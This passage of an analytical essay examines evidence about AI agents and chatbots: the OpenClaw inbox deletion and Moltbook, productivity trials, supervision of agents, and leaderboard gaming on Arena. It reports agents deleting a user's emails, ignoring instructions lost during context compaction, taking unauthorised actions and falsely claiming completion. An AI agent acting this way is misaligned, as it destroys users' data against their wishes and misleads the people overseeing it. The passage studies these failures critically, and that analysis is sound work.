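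Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails, Gizmodo wrote that OpenClaw deleted Yue's entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. That entry relies on one news report of Yue's own account and lists no response from OpenClaw's developers. There is little reason to doubt that something like this happened, since Yue had nothing to gain by making herself look careless, but no one has published logs that would confirm the number of emails or the cause.

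According to Yue, this happened because the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model carries on without it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a similar case from a study in which researchers deliberately probed OpenClaw agents. An agent managing email had been told never to answer outsiders, but after hundreds of turns it replied to a polite message from one.

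Yue had been more careful than most people. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, where it did well, before giving it the real one. The real inbox was larger, which is presumably why the session grew long enough to need compaction, the step that failed. If the test inbox never triggered compaction, the weeks of success were good evidence about how the agent handled small inboxes but no evidence about what it would do after compaction.

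A better precaution would have been to give the agent permission to read emails but not to delete them. Such a restriction holds even if the model loses or ignores its instructions. Replit took the same approach when it blocked its agent from the production database instead of writing a sterner instruction. But many of OpenClaw's attractions depend on broad access. Ma and colleagues found users expanding its access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

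### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. People could watch but were not supposed to post. People soon shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and planning a private language. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

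The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and that anyone could post as an "agent" without using AI. The database also exposed 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some containing passwords to other services. Moltbook's founder had written none of the code himself, instead describing the site to an AI that built it. The site was therefore also an unintended demonstration of AI programming, and its security failure was real. Moltbook closed the holes within about three hours of Wiz's first report.

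MIT Technology Review found that a person posing as a bot had written the post Karpathy shared, according to Business Today (2026). The posts that AI wrote came from agents that their owners had set up and instructed. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of this as "more puppetry than autonomy".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity was human. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean, and classed agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes that Li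 traced had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. If an agent decides whether to post each time it wakes, and posts with probability q, the ratio is √(1 − q). An agent that posts a quarter of the times it wakes would score 0.87 with no human involvement, and it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to score below 0.5. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation counted that gap as an interval, even an agent that posted every four hours for the rest of the fortnight would score just over 1.

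The percentages are therefore doubtful, but the viral posts are suspect even without them. People could post freely as agents, and at least one of the most famous posts came from a person. Thousands of agents did read and answer each other, so the whole thing wasn't fake. Their conversations were mostly shallow, with 93.8% of comments replying to a post rather than to another comment.

### Feeling faster

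Anyone who uses an agent for their own work is also testing it, and usually judges the result by feel. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how reliable that judgement was. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether AI was allowed.

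Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

This result is often quoted as if it described AI in general, but it concerns tools from early 2025 and people who knew their code very well. METR (2026) published an update in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers:

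| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, though neither rules out zero effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Selection makes AI look worse here because the experiment lost the people and tasks that AI helped most, whereas a fan's channel makes AI look better by leaving out failures.

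Developers also found it hard to report their time when they did something else while an agent worked. A job might take an agent two hours but need only ten minutes of its user's labour. In such cases, elapsed time isn't enough to show whether the agent made the user faster, and neither is the user's own sense of speed.

The agents have improved since those experiments, and people report much larger gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

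There is some evidence besides self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. I think coding agents now very likely speed up many programmers substantially, but the 2025 trial is still a good reason to distrust any individual's estimate of the speedup.

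### Approving more and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn this off. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people's use of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. The Decoder reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. The same summary reports that the rate at which users interrupted Claude while it was working rose from 5% to about 9%.

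The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching but have changed how they supervise. Instead of approving every step, they let the agent work and intervene when it goes the wrong way. Taken alone, the first figure looks like overtrust, where people stop checking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, much as drivers relax when their car rarely needs correcting.

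Approving every step by hand may not be very good supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. For example, a user who reads only one request in ten has a 10% chance of catching a single harmful action. Somebody who approves automatically but glances at the work every few minutes could easily do better, provided the harm takes longer than that to become serious.

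But the figures don't prove that experienced users supervise better. New users can refuse a proposed action they dislike, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The two increases may come from different sessions, with users interrupting often when they work closely with Claude and leaving it unwatched when they approve everything. People who had a bad accident early may have quit before reaching 750 sessions. The Greek Courier (2026) also reproduces a caveat from Anthropic's study that some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect preference more than growing trust, since everyone starts with manual approval.

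To settle the question, Anthropic would need to compare users with different levels of experience on similar tasks and measure what share of harmful actions each group stopped before the actions took effect. I suspect the change is mostly good for programming. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so if they interrupt an agent ten minutes late, they lose ten minutes. The same habit is dangerous with an inbox or a live database, where an agent can do damage in seconds. Yue was watching and tried to interrupt, but many of the emails were gone by the time she reached the computer.

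### Old failures and new successes

The best available check on demonstrations of agents doing paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025). It tests agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, that human professionals had already completed. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. Unlike a video of an Upwork job, the index counts every project an agent fails.

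In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting.

A clip from October 2025 of an agent botching a freelance project was representative at the time, because the best agent then failed 39 times out of 40. Someone who still relies on that clip would expect one acceptable result from 40 projects, but the best agent would now produce about 16 or 17. The clip is genuine and the tester may have been careful, but it shows a system that people would no longer use.

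A new clip of a success misleads in the other direction, because the best agent still fails on almost 59% of these projects. A business that handed over ten without checking them should expect about six to fall short. The viewer's own agent may also be weaker than the one in the clip. Anthropic's table lists scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about half that of Fable 5.2.

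Viewers also cannot tell from clips how much agents have improved. With the best agent of October 2025, an enthusiast who tried 30 projects had a 53% chance of at least one success to post. With Fable 5.2, a critic who tries three projects has a 20% chance of seeing all three fail. Someone who saw only that success and those failures could conclude that agents had become worse, even though the success rate had risen more than sixteenfold.

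The index also leaves out the kind of damage reported by Lemkin and by Yue, who is one of the index's authors. It measures only the finished work, so an agent could score well despite deleting something along the way. The trap tests in *Trust and Task Completion* come closer to measuring such damage, because they check whether an agent kept the user's trust on errands designed to induce mistakes. Fo did so in 94% of the runs that both agents attempted, and OpenClaw in 74%. Everyday errands contain fewer traps, so both agents would probably break a user's trust less often in normal use than in these tests. But an agent with access to an inbox may run hundreds of errands a year, and a single mistake could permanently delete its owner's emails.

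## Turning user reports into usable evidence

A screenshot of a bad answer is of little use to a developer because it seldom shows how many times the user tried, how the system answered similar questions, or enough of the conversation to repeat the test. Several tools and procedures supply part of this missing information, but most leave some other problem unsolved.

### Comparing before reporting

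*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that guides ordinary users through a search for harmful biases in an image generator. The site gives some structure to what earlier researchers called everyday algorithm auditing. The user enters two prompts and sees the resulting pictures side by side. A sidebar keeps all earlier prompts, and users who need ideas can open worked examples from expert audits or see which topics other users have neglected. In the report form, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. Other users can then discuss the report.

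Forty-five students at an American university used the site to test Stable Diffusion. They worked alone for 40 minutes and could then comment on each other's reports for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, which 84 crowd workers checked for clarity and sense. Deng and colleagues then showed the results to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry.

Comparing prompts seems to have helped most. One student thought the pictures for "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared beside pictures of noticeably better quality for "Indian people". About three quarters of the reports compared prompts this way.

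Comparing two small batches can also mislead. In one case the students discussed, each prompt yielded six pictures. If a feature appears in half of all pictures whichever prompt is used, the number of pictures with that feature will still differ by three or more between two batches of that size about 15% of the time. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they filed, and across five such comparisons the chance of at least one gap that large is 55%. Generating more pictures from the same two prompts before reporting would remove most of these false alarms.

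The industry evaluators most valued users' explanations of why a picture was harmful and to whom. One said a tick-box to mark reports about the writer's own identity would help the team decide how much weight to give them. Several would first fix whatever had surprised other users, and one reasoned that people would react the same way if somebody posted it on Twitter. Deng and colleagues rightly worry that setting priorities this way protects the company's reputation more than the people harmed.

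Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret, perhaps because the form didn't ask what the picture was for. The crowd check caught many of these, but in a few cases most of the crowd workers didn't understand a harm that every member of the research team did, possibly because few of the workers belonged to the same group as the report's writer. A majority vote could therefore discard reports of harms that a company's own staff would never have thought of.

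The worked examples had a similar drawback. Students who opened more of them filed more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but those reports were often slight variations on the examples. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups.

The study had no comparison group working without the site, so it can't show how much the site added. The evaluators also judged reports about a model that wasn't theirs. They said they could act on such reports, but nobody has yet followed one through to a fix.

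### Checking thousands of outputs from twenty ratings

A user who finds three bad decisions by a content filter doesn't know how many more there are. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a tool called IndieLabel. The paper tests the tool on Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic comments are, which newspapers use to moderate reader comments.

An IndieLabel user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel combines these ratings with the individual ratings in Perspective's training data to predict how the user would rate a much larger set of comments. The user then picks a topic, sees a chart of where Perspective agrees and disagrees with the predictions, reads some of the comments, and selects examples for a report. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an audit of several topics takes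 about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits, and some that experts had rarely or never reported. Perspective missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Some users also thought it flagged too many comments that merely discussed race or sexual assault.

Unlike a collection of screenshots, the chart shows disagreements as a share of the comments, but it counts predicted opinions rather than the user's actual ones. If a user disagrees with Perspective about 5% of comments, and the predictions of the user's opinion are wrong for another 5%, about half the disagreements on the chart will be false. Reading the examples before reporting them catches these errors one at a time but doesn't correct the chart's total.

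Users also disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable. More ratings can't settle that, so the developer has to choose between these views. The method also needs individual ratings like those behind Perspective, which outsiders may struggle to get if the company won't cooperate.

### Voting without knowing the model

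Testers who know which model is answering may favour it, and they can choose which results to post. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena and then Arena, removes both problems for the individual voter. The user enters any prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie or neither. The site collects the votes whatever the outcome.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, R:

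P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can therefore rank two models that users have never compared directly, as long as shared comparisons with other models link them.

In May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth, according to Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. For a 50-point gap, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so the leader should win 1/1.75, or 57%, of its decisive votes against number fifty. (They give 53%, which is what the formula yields with e in place of 10.)

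Measuring such small gaps takes many votes. When a model faces an equally good opponent whose score is known, the 95% margin of error after n votes is roughly 680/√n points. That is 22 points after 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 18,500 votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest.

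A vote also records which answer somebody liked, and a voter who can't spot an invented fact may well prefer the answer that contains it. The voters and their questions are also an unusual sample. A released set of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) calls the site's rankings indicative rather than definitive because its users are self-selected.

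Moondra and colleagues found that model rankings differed greatly by language. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They included groups with as few as 50 votes, about two appearances per model, so chance must explain part of the variation. Still, someone who writes in Arabic has good reason to distrust a ranking based mostly on other languages.

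### The dispute over private testing

Blind voting stops voters from choosing which results count, but developers could still do so. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million votes and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

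To show the effect of choosing the best score, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlap. They do, and with margins of that size, two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the criticism still holds if the difference is luck, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck.

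The two sides disagreed more seriously about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle the question, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the site, objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

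A rough check supports LMArena if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 results will on average be 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. With 27 versions and only 1,000 votes each, the best result would be about 22 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, and LMArena sees nothing wrong with a company using the site to find its best one. That seems fair as long as the company then releases the version it tested.

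Eleven extra points hardly matter to a user, because they raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to 51.6%. They matter more in advertising, because with 50 models within 50 points of each other, as in May 2026, they would move a model up about ten places. New votes do dilute the bias, as LMArena says, but slowly. If a model got 3,000 votes in private and another 3,000 after release, half the bias would remain in the combined score.

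In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it submitted was customised to please human voters. The votes were therefore for a different model from the ordinary Llama 4 that people downloaded.

Singh and colleagues also complained that companies with many versions on the site received more of its users' prompts, which they could train on. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a test built from Arena prompts, up from 23.5% without such data. Its score on a general knowledge test didn't improve. LMArena replied that the first test used an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the gain on the real site is unknown. The experiment still suggests that a developer can train a model to do well on Arena's kind of question without making it better at much else.

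Arena has since adopted some of the five recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The right-hand column follows Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated number |
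| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Show models in proportion to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments, and votes reweighted to compensate |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists other fixes, including a limit on repeated prompts that removed about 10% of votes and a filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, Arena corrected for a tendency to favour the reply on the left in one type of comparison. Even so, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that any leaderboard using the Bradley-Terry model can still be manipulated.

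Arena now has a commercial stake as well. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Arena's newer leaderboard for agents relies less on preference. One of its scores originally measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command, so an agent that never failed got no credit. In October 2026, Arena replaced this score with failures per command. The same month, it started an index of unauthorised actions and false claims of completion in real sessions, harms that users can easily miss when they vote on the finished answer.

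### Getting a report to someone who can act

Posting a failure online may attract attention, but a chatbot's feedback button can send the company the conversation itself. Anthropic's engineers often lacked those conversations in 2025. A private report doesn't warn other users, though, and the company alone decides whether to act on it. Drivers in the United States can also complain to NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator.

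Companies sometimes invite reports. Deng and colleagues mention a 2021 challenge in which Twitter asked users to look for bias in its image-cropping program, and a feedback contest that OpenAI ran for ChatGPT. If prizes go only to people who find failures, users have no reason to report the attempts that went well. One evaluator Deng and colleagues interviewed thought it unfair to pay only for finished reports, but feared that people would fake attempts if the company paid for those too.

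*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a broader proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The proposal called on AI developers to give independent researchers better protection, a standard for reporting flaws, and a system for coordinating the reports.

Standardized reports are useful because investigators can match them. NHTSA noticed the junction in Joppa because several reports named it, and reports of a chatbot failure would need to identify the prompt and version just as precisely. Coordination across developers matters because their models often have the same flaws. Chatbots from four companies failed the original car wash question, and a private report to one company would have left the other three uninformed.

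Users may also need legal protection, because testing a chatbot's safeguards means trying to get past them, which the terms of service may forbid. The company could close the tester's account or threaten to sue. The FSD testers who refused interviews because they feared losing access show that people may keep quiet even without a lawsuit. A company could remove much of the risk it poses to testers by publishing a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

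Longpre and Appel write mainly about independent researchers, so hobbyists might not be covered. Deng and colleagues want lawmakers to protect ordinary users as well as experts. But good intentions can't be the only condition for protection, since the Tesla owners who tested their cars on real children presumably meant well. A workable rule would also require testers to avoid endangering others, leave strangers' data alone, and give the company reasonable time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish instructions for exploiting it.

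### A minimal report

A hobbyist can make most chatbot tests usable by other people by reporting nine items, without writing a scientific paper. With small changes, the same items would work for tests of a car or an agent.

Suppose Dana, an invented user, posts a screenshot in which a chatbot says a cake recipe is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. The recipe includes marzipan, which contains almonds. Dana's caption is "This thing will kill somebody". Here is what Dana could add:

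| Item | Dana's entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model name as shown in the app, 3 November | Readers may blame a newer or older model |
| Settings | New chat each time, memory and web search off, no saved instructions | A hidden instruction could have caused the answer |
| Full input | The whole recipe and the exact question | The recipe might not have mentioned marzipan |
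| Number of attempts | 20, chosen in advance | Dana could stop whenever the count looked bad |
| All outcomes | 14 warnings about almonds, 4 answers of "safe", 2 requests for more detail | Four failures could be four out of four or four out of 400 |
| Human interventions | None, and no follow-up questions | A hint could have produced or prevented the error |
| Stake | Owns no AI shares, but runs a recipe site that competes with chatbots for readers | Readers couldn't judge the motive for selecting results |
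| Raw record | All 20 conversations | Nobody could check how Dana classified the answers |
| Independent repeat | Ravi, a stranger, used the same version and settings and got 3 answers of "safe" in 20 | Dana might have made a mistake or faked the result |

Dana should leave the original screenshot out of the count. That failure was the reason for starting the test, so including it would bias the estimated failure rate upward.

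The screenshot alone, if genuine, showed only that the failure can happen, which is the first use of a test. The full report is much stronger evidence of this because a stranger has reproduced the failure, but it doesn't yet show what conditions cause it. Dana could replace "marzipan" with "ground almonds" and run another 20 attempts. If the chatbot gave a warning every time, it probably sometimes misses the nuts in an ingredient whose name doesn't mention them. A developer could test that with pesto or praline.

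The report also supports the second use, estimating how often the failure happens, but only for this question, version and settings. Dana and Ravi got 7 dangerous answers in 40 attempts, or 17.5%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 33%. This is not a precise estimate for allergy questions in general, since Dana chose this recipe after seeing it fail. To estimate a general rate, Dana would need to sample recipes without knowing how the chatbot would answer.

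The third use is deciding whether to rely on the system. The report is enough to justify not using this version to check a cake for an allergic guest, because even the low end of the interval is about one dangerous answer in 14. But even if all 40 answers had been correct, the host would still have to read the ingredients, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%.
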